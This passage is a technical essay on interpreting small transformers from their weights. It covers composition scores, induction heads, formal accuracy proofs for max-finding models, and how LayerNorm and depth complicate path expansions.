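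Elhage and colleagues had already seen more complicated induction heads in other models. Some two-layer models have a first-layer head that attends slightly further back than the previous token. They presumed that this lets an induction head use the two-sided part of the score to compare more than one token. For instance, the head could check whether the token before the present one matches the token two places before the source.

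### How much a high score means

In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) criticize the composition score even when it is computed correctly. They object that a few strong directions can dominate it, and that it changes when the weights are rescaled in ways that leave the product of two heads' matrices the same. Their alternative compares two 64-dimensional subspaces by summing $\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between each pair of matched directions. It ignores how strongly each head uses those directions, and gives a score of 64 when the subspaces overlap completely.

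The two measures were compared on a two-layer attention-only model with two previous-token heads and one strongest induction head. The new measure was high for both links between a previous-token head and the induction head, and low for all other pairs of heads. The composition score was high for only one of those links and noisier for the other pairs. The new measure is therefore better at picking out induction circuits, at least in this model. But it also counts directions that a head hardly uses, so it can overstate how much information passes between two heads.

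The choice of measure can change which pairs look important. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.84 to 0.89 over all pairs of heads, but only −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% by either measure.

Wang calculated the composition score for every pair of heads in seven GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia models, and found that 70–89% of pairs were far above or far below the random baseline. But the strongest links included the known induction circuits. A score above chance is therefore weak evidence of a particular circuit, and one near the top of the ranking is better evidence.

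Heads can also communicate through a very small part of the residual stream. *Talking Heads* (2024) looked for such channels in GPT-2's weights and found one- or two-dimensional channels for one case of Q-composition and one of V-composition, but none for K-composition. A signal this narrow may have little effect on a norm that covers all 64 dimensions of a head.

The score is also useful for following a model through training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked K-composition scores in a two-layer model between the heads that became previous-token heads and those that became induction heads. These scores rose as the circuit formed, while the induction heads' scores with other first-layer heads fell in later stages.

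In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of how the first half of the circuit appears. They trained a single attention layer to output the previous token at each position. With too few examples, the head attended evenly to the whole text. At around 300 examples, it switched abruptly to the previous token. When they replaced softmax with linear attention, the change was gradual, so softmax seems to cause the jump. The experiment varied the amount of training data rather than the length of training, so it only indirectly explains why induction heads appear suddenly during a single training run.

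### Eigenvalue evidence for induction

A composition score shows that one head can read another's output, but not what the later head does with it. An induction head needs a matching matrix and a copying matrix. Elhage and colleagues tested for both with the eigenvalue ratio they had used to detect copying.

A positive eigenvalue of the matching matrix means that some mixture of present tokens raises the score of sources preceded by the same mixture. Elhage and colleagues plotted each head by its ratios for the key-side QK term and the OV circuit. All the induction heads were in the corner where both ratios are strongly positive.

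They asked whether this was circular, since they had first noticed these heads because of their high K-composition and were now examining the K-composition term. They answered that a large product need not have positive eigenvalues. For example, multiplying a matrix by −1 leaves its norm the same but reverses the sign of every eigenvalue. A head with strong K-composition could just as well avoid sources preceded by the current token. K-composition also does not affect whether a head's OV circuit copies.

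The bug makes the worry a little more serious. Leaving aside the embeddings, the swapped product has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the correct one. The sum of their squared magnitudes can't exceed the product's squared norm, so choosing heads by the faulty score favoured heads whose eigenvalues could be large. But the faulty score is also a norm, so it can't distinguish positive eigenvalues from negative ones, and the theory could still have failed the test.

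The ratio is still an imperfect test for matching, as it was for copying. One problem is specific to QK tables. Adding a constant to every entry in a row has no effect on attention, but it can change the eigenvalues. For example, these two matching matrices produce identical attention patterns:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\ 0&1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} -1&-2\\ -2&-1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first has eigenvalues 1 and 1, so its ratio is 1. The second has eigenvalues 1 and −3, so its ratio is −0.5. Subtracting each row's average before computing the eigenvalues would remove this ambiguity. The ambiguity is unlikely to explain why every induction head ended up in the same corner, but it means a low ratio doesn't rule out matching.

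The two ratios also leave out part of the mechanism. They show what would happen if the first-layer head attended to the previous token, but whether it does depends on the position vectors and the softmax. Elhage and colleagues saw that it does by looking at attention patterns.

### What these circuits compute

In the simplest description, an induction head finds one earlier match and copies what followed. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a "statistical induction head" that can use several matches, because it attends to every position that follows an earlier occurrence of the current state. If B came next three times and C once, such a head would favour B by three to one.

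D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, went further and worked out what happens when the matching isn't exact. They used random sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend on the last $k$ tokens. In their construction, $k$ first-layer heads copy the tokens one to $k$ places back, and a single second-layer head compares the present context with the context before each source. In the simplest case, each matching token adds $\beta$ to the score. The predicted probability of token $m$ is then

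$$P(m) = \frac{\sum_{s:\,x_s = m} e^{\beta n_s}}{\sum_s e^{\beta n_s}}$$

where $x_s$ is the token at position $s$ and $n_s$ is how many of the $k$ tokens before it match the present context.

Suppose $k$ is 2 and the text so far contains one full match, three partial matches and nine positions with no match. If C follows the full match and D follows each partial match, the probabilities depend strongly on $\beta$:

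| Next token | Matching tokens | Probability if $\beta = 2$ | Probability if $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | 64% | 98% |
| D | 1 | 26% | 2% |
| All others | 0 | 10% | under 0.1% |

At $\beta = 5$, the head practically ignores partial matches and predicts by counting what followed exact ones, which is how induction heads are usually described. But exact matches of long contexts are rare, and counting gives zero probability to any token that hasn't yet followed one. At $\beta = 2$, the head also uses partial matches. Classical language models based on word counts handle rare contexts with similar methods, known as smoothing.

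A token at the beginning of the text can give an idle head somewhere to attend, and it also allows another kind of smoothing. If it always gets the same score and supports every possible next token equally, its effect is like adding a fixed number of imaginary occurrences of each token. Many real matches outweigh these imaginary ones.

D'Angelo and colleagues then trained two-layer models on sequences with $k = 2$ and five possible tokens. Some were ordinary transformers with LayerNorm and an MLP layer, and these also learned first-layer heads that copy from one and two places back and a second-layer head that matches contexts. In sequences where shorter contexts were informative, the trained models attended to partial matches too, and predicted better than exact counting with any fixed number of imaginary occurrences. A hand-built model with two adjustable numbers, one for each of the two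 preceding tokens, predicted equally well. This is good evidence for soft matching in these models, though sequences built from five tokens are much simpler than natural text.

The matching matrices $2I$ and $5I$ both have an eigenvalue ratio of 1, but they lead to quite different predictions in the table above. The ratio can show that a head matches tokens, but we need the size of the matrix's entries to know how strictly the head matches them.

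A two-layer model can rely more on Q- and V-composition than on K-composition. Adhikari also trained a two-layer model with one head per layer to find which of two names appeared only once. To test each kind of composition, Adhikari subtracted the first head's output from the input to the second head's queries, keys or values. Accuracy fell by about 100% for queries, 93% for values and 27% for keys.

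The order of the tokens helps explain the large effect of queries. Both names appear before either is repeated, and no head can attend to later tokens, so the keys at the first two names can't contain information about which name will be repeated. The query comes from the final token, after the repeat, so it can contain that information. An induction head instead depends on what came before the source, which the source position can gather for its key.

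Adhikari summarizes the two-layer model as composing mainly through queries and keys, but this fits poorly with the 93% drop for values. Values mattered much more than keys, unlike in the 2021 model, where virtual heads had little effect. The task also didn't require composition, since Adhikari's one-layer model with two heads solved it perfectly.

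## Which claims rest on the weights alone

The 2021 paper says that one can read the bigram and skip-trigram tables of a one-layer model "without running the model". Induction heads have a similar reputation, but Elhage and colleagues ran their two-layer model several times before they settled on what those heads do. The phrase "from the weights" can mean any of these:

- Researchers *compute* a quantity, such as an entry of an OV circuit, without a forward pass.
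- They *form* a hypothesis without having seen the model process any text.
- They *accept* a conclusion without checking it against the model's behaviour.

A finding can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, someone might watch a model repeat a phrase, guess that a certain head copies tokens, and then confirm the guess by computing the eigenvalues of the head's OV circuit from its weights.

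*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes an unusually strict setting, in which a language model receives another network's weights as text and cannot run that network. By contrast, the paper says, earlier methods, including the 2021 framework, need activations from forward passes, access to internal states, or both. This is a fair description of the framework's work on induction heads, but not of its one-layer tables.

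### The 2021 findings

| Finding | Computed from the weights? | Hypothesis formed from them? | Accepted on them alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The zero-layer model's bigram table | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The skip-trigram entries of one-layer heads | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 of 12 one-layer heads copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which heads compose through keys | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an error |
| A first-layer head attends to the previous token | No | No | No |
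| Induction heads repeat what followed an earlier match | No | No | No |
| Induction heads have matching and copying matrices | Yes | No | Yes |
| Virtual heads matter little | Partly | Yes | No |

The middle column follows the order in which the paper presents its evidence. The research itself followed that order less neatly, because the team was experimenting on language models, some of them large, while it developed the framework.

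For the two-layer model, the K-composition scores showed the researchers which heads to look at. To find out what those heads do, Elhage and colleagues ran the model on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* and plotted each head's value-weighted attention pattern:

$$A_{ij}\,\lVert v_j \rVert$$

A value-weighted attention plot multiplies each attention weight by the length of the value vector, so it shows roughly how much the head moves from each position. An ordinary attention plot can mislead because inactive heads often attend to a token with a very small value vector. The weighted plot makes those positions faint.

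The second-layer heads often attended to an earlier copy of the next token, for example inside the names Dursley and Potters. The researchers also calculated how much one of these heads raised the logit of the correct next token at various points in the paragraph. They got the idea of an induction head from these results. They warned that patterns on one passage, especially a well-known one, couldn't show how the heads behave in general.

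The researchers next drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary and repeated the random sequence three times. Knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help on such a text, and the model can't have memorized it. The induction heads still attended to the right places. This is strong evidence, as the researchers concluded, that the heads can match and copy arbitrary tokens. But it doesn't show how much of what the heads do on normal text is induction, or how they find the match.

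The eigenvalue test examined the mechanism over the whole vocabulary, which no single text covers, but only as an average over tokens. It also depended on the earlier runs, because the researchers knew which matrices should match and which should copy only after seeing what the heads do.

The composition scores and the eigenvalues rest on the weights alone, but discovering what induction heads do, and showing that they do it on actual text, required other evidence.

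### Measuring the virtual heads

Virtual heads appear only when one multiplies out the equations, so there is no activation that a researcher could simply set to zero. Elhage and colleagues found a way to remove them by running the model repeatedly:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns forced. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place.
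3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in step 2.
4. Repeat, each time adding the outputs saved in the run before.

Let $e$ stand for the embeddings, and let $H_1$ and $H_2$ stand for everything the heads in each layer do under the frozen patterns. The final residual stream is then:

| Step | Final residual stream | Paths included |
|---|---|---|
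| 2 | $e$ | Direct path |
| 3 | $e + H_1 e + H_2 e$ | Direct path and single heads |
| 4 | $e + H_1 e + H_2(e + H_1 e)$ | All paths, including virtual heads |

In a two-layer model, step 4 restores the original output. The drop in loss from step 2 to step 3 measures what the single heads add. The drop from step 3 to step 4, which was small, measures what the virtual heads add.

The weights had already suggested that virtual heads matter little, since the V-composition scores were low. But those scores measure only the size of a matrix product. A large product can have little effect if the two heads rarely attend to useful positions, and many small products might matter together. The software error in the Frobenius norms also affected the V-composition scores. It did not affect the ablation, which therefore provided independent evidence for the same conclusion.

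The ablation measures the average loss over the text the researchers used, so removing a virtual head that was essential on one text in ten thousand would hardly change the result.

Later work on induction heads relied even more on running models. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues studied how much the heads contribute to in-context learning, and several other groups reproduced the basic results. Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing, which replaces the activations that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activations from other inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the model should behave the same way after the replacement. Chris Olah thought this work mostly refined the description of what the heads match, and did not show that the heads do unrelated things.

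### The argument for weight-only evidence

Why would anyone prefer the weights, if running the model is so informative? The usual argument goes like this:

1. The weights fix the model's output on every input.
2. The path expansion rewrites the model exactly.
3. We can understand each term of the expansion by itself.
4. So an account built from these terms also covers inputs that nobody has tested.

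The weights, architecture and rounding of the computer's arithmetic together determine the output, but this alone doesn't make the weights easier to learn from than the outputs. In the zero-layer model, multiplying out the whole table amounts to running the model on all 50,000 possible inputs. This is feasible only because the model's output depends only on the current token. A model that takes 2,048 tokens has far too many possible inputs to list, so reading its weights is useful only if we can reason about many inputs at once.

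The expansion is exact up to the LayerNorm scale factor, but the attention patterns in it depend on the whole text. Only the complete formula is exact, so a list of the largest table entries doesn't fully describe what the model computes.

The weakest premise is that we can understand each term by itself. Elhage and colleagues said that each path "can be reasoned about independently", which is true once the attention patterns are known, because the paths' contributions to the logits add up. But tokens compete for attention inside a head, which is how Shlegeris's two-head model computes XOR, and several heads can share one rule.

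The two-layer model provides another counterexample. In the expansion of the logits, the previous-token head has a term that shows how it directly raises or lowers them. Its more important effect is on where the induction heads attend, and that effect appears only in the expansion of their attention scores. The 2021 paper notes that anyone who overlooked K-composition would "totally misunderstand" the previous-token head.

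This weakens the conclusion about untested inputs. The complete set of tables does cover them, since one could use it to calculate the output for any text, but a forward pass gives the same output with less computation. We usually want interpretability to give us a general statement, such as "this head copies whatever it attends to". The evidence for such statements is often a summary like the eigenvalue ratio, which can be high even if the statement is false for some tokens.

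### Whether an explanation needs the data

Shlegeris thought the XOR example showed, more broadly, that a model's internals are so closely tied to facts about its data that interpretability researchers should accept this dependence instead of trying to avoid it.

Olah agreed that researchers should use data, just as someone reverse engineering an ordinary program would want to watch it run. But his main concern is whether models will be safe on inputs unlike those they were trained on. An explanation that holds only on familiar inputs may fail on these.

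An early investigation at Anthropic had made Olah wary of relying on narrow data. Olah looked only at arithmetic expressions to study how language models do arithmetic, and soon had a partial explanation. That explanation failed on the full range of training text, where the components that seemed to do arithmetic were doing other things, often as their main function. Olah described the investigation as casual, so it shows how work on narrow data can mislead but is only weak evidence about more careful work of this kind.

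Olah conceded that separating useful rules like "keep ... in mind" from faults like "keep ... in bay" requires a distribution of text or some outside standard of correctness. Olah saw some appeal in using a distribution to sort them automatically, since one could then ignore faults that the rest of the model corrects. But the resulting explanation might not carry over to other text.

I think the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the two of them want different things from an explanation. We need the data to explain what a weight is for, since training fitted the weight to that data, but we can work out what the weight would do on a strange input without it. Olah's protein comparison also points to an asymmetry, since we can work out from the binding strengths which proteins will block others, but we can't recover the binding strengths from a list of the usual blockages.

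That favours Olah's goal, but Shlegeris has a practical point, because researchers rarely have the complete account they would need. This applies to induction heads too. One participant in the discussion objected that the 2021 paper had described these heads by their behaviour on one kind of text, and that they also do an unknown amount of other work. Olah replied that most of them are at least primarily induction heads. Olah's main evidence came from running the model and informally looking at how the heads behaved on many random examples from the dataset.

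### Proofs about models that find the largest number

A formal proof is the strictest standard for accepting a conclusion, because it covers every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to write such proofs for very small models. They trained 151 one-layer attention-only models to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had a single head and a residual stream of width 32, and the models differed only in their random seeds. On average, they were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

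The QK and OV circuits suggest that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, whatever the last number in the sequence is. On the input 62, 62, 62, 63, the 63 therefore gets about 53% of the attention, which is enough for the model to answer 63. But if a model that reads twenty numbers used the same ratio, a 63 among nineteen 62s would get only 15%. So "attends to the largest number and copies it" is a good description of the head, but it doesn't guarantee the right answer.

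Each proof establishes a lower bound on a model's accuracy, and it has two parts. One is a general mathematical argument that a certain program, given the weights of any model with this architecture, never returns a number above that model's true accuracy. The other is a record of the program running on one particular set of weights. The researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs. They wrote 102 such programs: one brute-force, one cubic and 100 subcubic. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 models:

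| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, with a low-rank QK circuit | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| Subcubic, with a low-rank QK circuit and direct path | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |
| Quadratic for the QK circuit and direct path | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% |

**The brute-force proof** runs the model on all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) sequences and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) makes a related criticism of an earlier analysis that enumerated every input to a small network, because the resulting description was identical to the function it was supposed to explain and so compressed nothing.

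**The cubic proof** gets its name from the number of cases, which grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It uses the fact that, with a single head, whether the right answer beats a given wrong one depends on the sign of a sum with one term per token. Take the input 10, 20, 50, 7, and ignore the effects of position. Let $B$ be the part of the sum that comes from 50 and 7, and let $f(10)$ and $f(20)$ be the other two terms. Suppose the program has checked the simpler inputs 10, 10, 50, 7 and 20, 20, 50, 7, and the model gets both right:

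$$B + 2f(10) > 0 \qquad B + 2f(20) > 0$$

Averaging the two inequalities gives

$$B + f(10) + f(20) > 0$$

so the model must also get the original input right. The program therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most $64^3$ such combinations, or about 262,000, apart from differences in how often each number occurs. Position does have a slight effect in the trained models, so the program assumes the worst possible order. It also counts a sequence as wrong if the model fails on any of the simpler ones, and this caution costs a few percentage points.

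The subcubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They group all the numbers that are well below the largest one and assume that the head writes the most harmful output it could write for any of them. They find the worst case for the direct path separately, but these worst cases may never occur together. Suppose that one part of the model adds $k$ to a logit and another subtracts the same $k$, where $k$ can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always 0, but adding the two worst cases gives −10.

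Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the average effect of one part into the other before looking for the worst cases. Without this step, the basic subcubic proof guarantees only 34.9%, about half as much. The difference shows how much the bound weakens when the proof treats the terms of a path expansion separately. Although the terms are exact, a bound that ignores how they vary together can be very poor.

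The advantage of shorter proofs grows quickly with the length of the input. For models that read twenty numbers, the brute-force proof would take about $2^{148}$ operations, an estimated $2^{70}$ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy.

### What the proofs say about understanding

The brute-force proof doesn't qualify as weight-only analysis under the definition used so far, since it consists of millions of forward passes. The cubic proof also evaluates the model on chosen sequences. Unlike ordinary testing, the proofs reach conclusions that hold for every input, including those the program never tried. It also doesn't matter where the ideas for a proof came from. Gross and colleagues formed theirs partly by running models. For example, they found that accuracy barely changed when they removed the position-dependent part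 of the QK circuit.

They argue that short proofs require and provide understanding. To test this, they counted how many free values each proof looks up in the model instead of explaining. The brute-force proof leaves about $2^{30}$ such values, the cubic proof $2^{14}$, and the subcubic proofs $2^{12}$ or $2^{13}$. The pattern fits their claim but is weaker evidence than it seems, because a program that looks up more values naturally needs more operations.

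Some subcubic proofs treat the QK circuit as a table of rank 1, which records only the size of the source number. In one group of these proofs, models whose QK circuits were closer to rank 1 had better bounds, and closeness to rank 1 explained about 41% of the variation in the bound. So at a fixed proof length, a more accurate description of the model gave a better guarantee.

The proofs also bear on the dispute between Olah and Shlegeris. The OV circuits don't reliably copy the smallest numbers, typically those up to about 6. When four numbers are drawn uniformly from 0 to 63, all four are this small only about once in 7,000 sequences, so the fault hardly affects the accuracy, but it would matter constantly to a user who only entered small numbers. One can't state an expected accuracy without choosing a distribution of inputs. But since the proofs bound each group of inputs separately, one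 can reweight the groups for a different distribution. This is much like what Olah had in mind, although the new bound may be poor if little effort went into bounding the groups that now matter most.

### Why small errors ruin the short proofs

The part of the QK circuit that depends only on tokens is the product of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ with an embedding matrix on each side, and it is very nearly rank 1. Its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any vector, is about 7,800, and the next is about 13. A short proof can compute the rank-1 part exactly and bound the remainder.

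In the model that the researchers examined most closely, the remainder never changes the difference between two scores in the same row by more than 1.85. In the same units, one step up in size raises a number's score by about 7, so the remainder is harmless. Unfortunately, finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying out the four matrices, which is the work that a short proof tries to avoid. The alternatives give much larger limits:

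| Method | Limit on the error | Equivalent in steps of size |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out the remainder and inspect it | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four factors | 43 | 6 |
| Bound the differences one factor at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the Frobenius norms of the four factors | 2,732 | 391 |

With a limit of 43, the proof can't rule out that the head gives more attention to a number six below the largest than to the largest. In four random numbers, the largest is at least seven above all the others only about 65% of the time, so the proof would fail to cover roughly a third of all inputs. A limit of 2,732 is useless, since the numbers span only 63 steps. Multiplying some of the matrices but not all lowers the limit to 5.7, which is why the better subcubic proofs still guarantee something.

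The leftover parts of the four matrices look like random noise. Random errors mostly cancel when matrices are multiplied, but a proof has to assume they could all add up unless it can show why they don't. Gross and colleagues suspect that often there is no short reason. They call this problem compounding structureless errors. It appeared here within a single attention head and is very likely to be worse in a network with many layers.

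*Compact Proofs* also found no way to shorten the part of the proof that deals with the OV circuit, and it reports that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the models. It therefore works better as a demonstration of what a complete explanation would have to achieve than as a practical way to check models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses it this way, to grade explanations found by other means. A good explanation should yield a tight bound from a short proof.

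### Local guarantees and estimates

Covering fewer inputs is one way to make proofs feasible for larger models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked with sparse autoencoders and similar readable stand-ins for parts of a language model. They took a sentence, defined a region around it that includes versions with synonyms swapped in, and proved a limit on how far the stand-in could differ from the model within that region. In GPT-2, the limits got worse in later layers. The actual errors they found by searching for bad inputs also got worse, so the proof method was not the only cause.

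Retraining one autoencoder with the proof in mind reduced its error limit by about 90%. Even then, the researchers could guarantee that just two or three of the 20 most active features would stay in the top 20 when the wording changed; they had no guarantee for the rest. These guarantees are formal, but they don't rest on the weights alone. They hold near particular sentences, and the researchers had to run the model to find the region they cover at each layer, because their methods can't yet follow that region through the whole network.

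Gross and colleagues suggested another approach, which still covers the whole range of inputs but replaces guaranteed worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behavior. Gabriel Wu had already tried this in *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024), on a one-layer model that finds the largest of ten numbers. The estimator multiplies out the QK and OV circuits, then estimates how the attention scores, attention weights and logits are distributed over random inputs. It summarizes each distribution by ten averages, one for each tenth of the values, and mostly treats quantities as independent when it combines them.

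For a well-trained model, the method estimated the average probability given to the right answer as 0.99992, and the true value was 0.99990. This is an easy test, because almost any optimistic guess would be close for a model this good. Wu therefore repeated the test on 100 copies of the model with random noise added to all the weights. On these, the estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Each estimate took about three seconds. The method gives no warning when the independence assumption fails.

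Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center developed a more systematic version in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). Their method starts with a Gaussian distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. It tracks the means, the covariances and, if more precision is needed, higher-order measures of how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it outperformed random sampling over a wide range of amounts of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events, which is encouraging for safety because sampling tends to miss rare failures.

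These networks had random weights, so the result doesn't yet show that the method works on trained networks, whose weights are far from independent. The method doesn't require forward passes, but it still depends on the input distribution and needs a precise description of it, which is available for board games or formal mathematics but not for ordinary text.

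## Normalization and depth

LayerNorm does little to complicate the path expansion of a one-layer model, because one can normalize the token embeddings in advance. In a deeper model, later layers read vectors that depend on the text, so one can't normalize them in advance. Depth complicates the expansion even without LayerNorm, because later attention patterns depend on earlier ones.

### How LayerNorm rescales paths

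In symbols, LayerNorm turns a residual vector $x$ of width $d$ into

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, and so is multiplying by $\gamma$. If a layer then multiplies the result by a matrix $W$, we get

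$$W\,\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,W'x + W\beta \qquad \text{with} \qquad W' = W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\Big(I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. $W'$ and $W\beta$ are the same for every text, but $\sigma$ is different for every vector. Batch normalization, an older alternative, uses averages that stay fixed after training, so it folds into the weights completely. Elhage and colleagues suggested training models with it for this reason. But Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, note that it works less well in language models.

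Since $\sigma$ is a plain number, it can move to the front of a path. In a two-layer model, a virtual head made of $h_1$ and $h_2$ contributes the following to the logits at position $i$:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^{U}_i}\sum_{j}\sum_{k} \frac{A^{h_2}_{ij}}{\sigma^{(2)}_j}\,\frac{A^{h_1}_{jk}}{\sigma^{(1)}_k}\; W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E\, t_k$$

Here $\sigma^{(1)}$, $\sigma^{(2)}$ and $\sigma^U$ are the spreads before the first layer, the second layer and the unembedding. For fixed attention patterns, the divisions change only how strongly a given source token favours particular next tokens along this path, not which ones it favours.

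But the path through $h_1$ alone has no $\sigma^{(2)}$. Suppose that $h_1$ and the virtual head have the same table entry for some pair of tokens, and the same attention weights. The virtual head then adds half as much as $h_1$ if $\sigma^{(2)}_j$ is 2, and twice as much if it is 0.5. Since $\sigma^{(2)}_j$ depends on everything the first-layer heads wrote at position $j$, we can't tell from the weights alone which path matters more. We can still compare two second-layer heads that attend to the same position, because they share the factor.

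LayerNorm divides each attention score by the standard deviations of the destination and source residual vectors. The destination's standard deviation is the same for all sources, so it only makes the attention pattern sharper or more even. The source's standard deviation can change which token gets the most attention.

### A condition on position in GPT-2

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) splits the attention scores in the first layer of GPT-2 small into six terms and finds that this last effect is important there. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. The variance of these vectors is nearly constant over most positions but exceptionally high at the first. The score for the first position is negative before the division, so dividing it by a large spread brings it closer to zero, which makes it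 unusually high compared with the others.

Suppose the first token and a later one both have a score of −12 before the division. If the spread is 4 at the first position and 1 at the later one, the scores become −3 and −12. Softmax then gives the first token about 8,100 times as much attention as the later one. Someone who ignored the division would conclude that the two get equal attention.

Kamoda and colleagues describe this as an if-then condition that raises attention to the source token if it is the first token. They suggest that this makes the first token a default target for idle heads, at least in short texts. In longer texts, nearby tokens can score higher. The boost follows from the weights, but this account of its purpose is an interpretation.

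LayerNorm also affects comparisons between tokens, because rare tokens tend to have higher-variance embeddings (the rank correlation between frequency and variance is −0.63) and the division evens out this difference. Tables computed from the raw embeddings would therefore tend to exaggerate the effects of rare tokens.

The input to the first layer depends only on the token and its position, so one can calculate the spread for each of the roughly 51 million combinations without a forward pass. From the second layer on, the spread also depends on the rest of the text.

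### Removing LayerNorm from trained models

The division is a nuisance, but a model might be trained to work with a constant in place of each $\sigma$, because the spread of the residual stream varies little from text to text, except at the first token and at the markers that separate documents. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, tried this on GPT-2 small. Replacing every $\sigma$ at once broke the model beyond repair, but replacing them one at a time, with a little further training after each step, worked.

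The procedure took about two hours on one graphics processor. The loss on web text was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same further training but kept LayerNorm. On a more varied collection of text, the difference was 0.05. Heimersheim estimated very roughly that this is like shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters.

Baroni and colleagues extended the method to the whole GPT-2 family, up to 1.5 billion parameters. These are their losses on a varied collection of text, after they had filtered out sequences with tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data:

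| Model | Original | Without LayerNorm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.876 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.635 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.516 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.399 | 0.025 |

Training for longer did not close the gap with models that kept LayerNorm. On the unfiltered text, the largest model's average loss rose to 130, although its median loss was close to the original's. A very small number of sequences raised the average, apparently because the model was extremely confident in wrong predictions.

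In the new models, the usual estimate of a head's direct effect on a logit is exact. Researchers compute it by multiplying the head's output by the unembedding while keeping the spread fixed. With LayerNorm, though, removing the head would also change the spread. Suppose the final residual vector is (3, 4), LayerNorm divides it by its length, and the logit is the first coordinate of the result, 3/5 or 0.6. If one head wrote (0, 4), the usual calculation gives it no effect on this logit. Without that head, the vector would be (3, 0) and the logit would be 1, so the head actually lowers the logit by 0.4.

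Baroni and colleagues found that the usual calculation of effects on the logits, which holds the spread fixed, was off by about 49% of the average effect size in GPT-2 small. The error was zero in the model without LayerNorm. The same caveat applies to OV tables, which also give a head's effect on the logits with the spread held fixed.

Some parts of GPT-2 seem to work mainly through the spread. "Confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer have large output weights but move all the logits by nearly the same amount. Softmax ignores a uniform shift, so a table of these neurons' direct effects on the logits would make them look almost useless. But they also lengthen the residual vector, so LayerNorm shrinks everything else and the model becomes less certain. Replacing the activity of three such neurons with its average made GPT-2 Medium's predictions worse, but had no effect in the version without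 LayerNorm, which was also overconfident.

Heimersheim took the small drop in performance after removing LayerNorm as evidence that treating it as linear probably doesn't hide important behaviour. I think this goes a little too far. The experiments show that a model much like GPT-2 can do without LayerNorm's division, but the model could have learned to do the same work in another way during the further training. In GPT-2 Medium, the residual vector of the first token normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but it stays between 300 and 500 in the version without LayerNorm. That version is easier to read, but what we learn from it may not be true of the original.

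### Counting the paths

Even if every spread were constant, a deep model would have far too many paths to read. At each layer, a path either goes through one of $H$ heads or skips the layer, so with attention held fixed the logits are a sum of $(1+H)^L$ terms for $L$ layers. With 12 heads per layer, a two-layer model has 169 terms and a twelve-layer model has about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$.

Dong and colleagues counted paths by their length. The number of paths that pass through exactly $l$ heads is

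$$\binom{L}{l} H^l$$

because one first chooses which layers to use and then a head in each. For twelve layers of 12 heads, this gives:

| Heads on the path | Number of paths |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 144 |
| 2 | 9,504 |
| 3 | 380,160 |
| 10, 11 or 12 | about $2.2 \times 10^{13}$ |

About 94% of all paths pass through ten or more heads.

Attention scores have even more terms, because they have a query side and a key side. A head in the twelfth layer reads the output of eleven earlier layers, so each side is a sum of $13^{11}$ terms. The score for that one head has one term for each pair, or $13^{22} \approx 3 \times 10^{24}$ in total.

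### Dropping most of the terms

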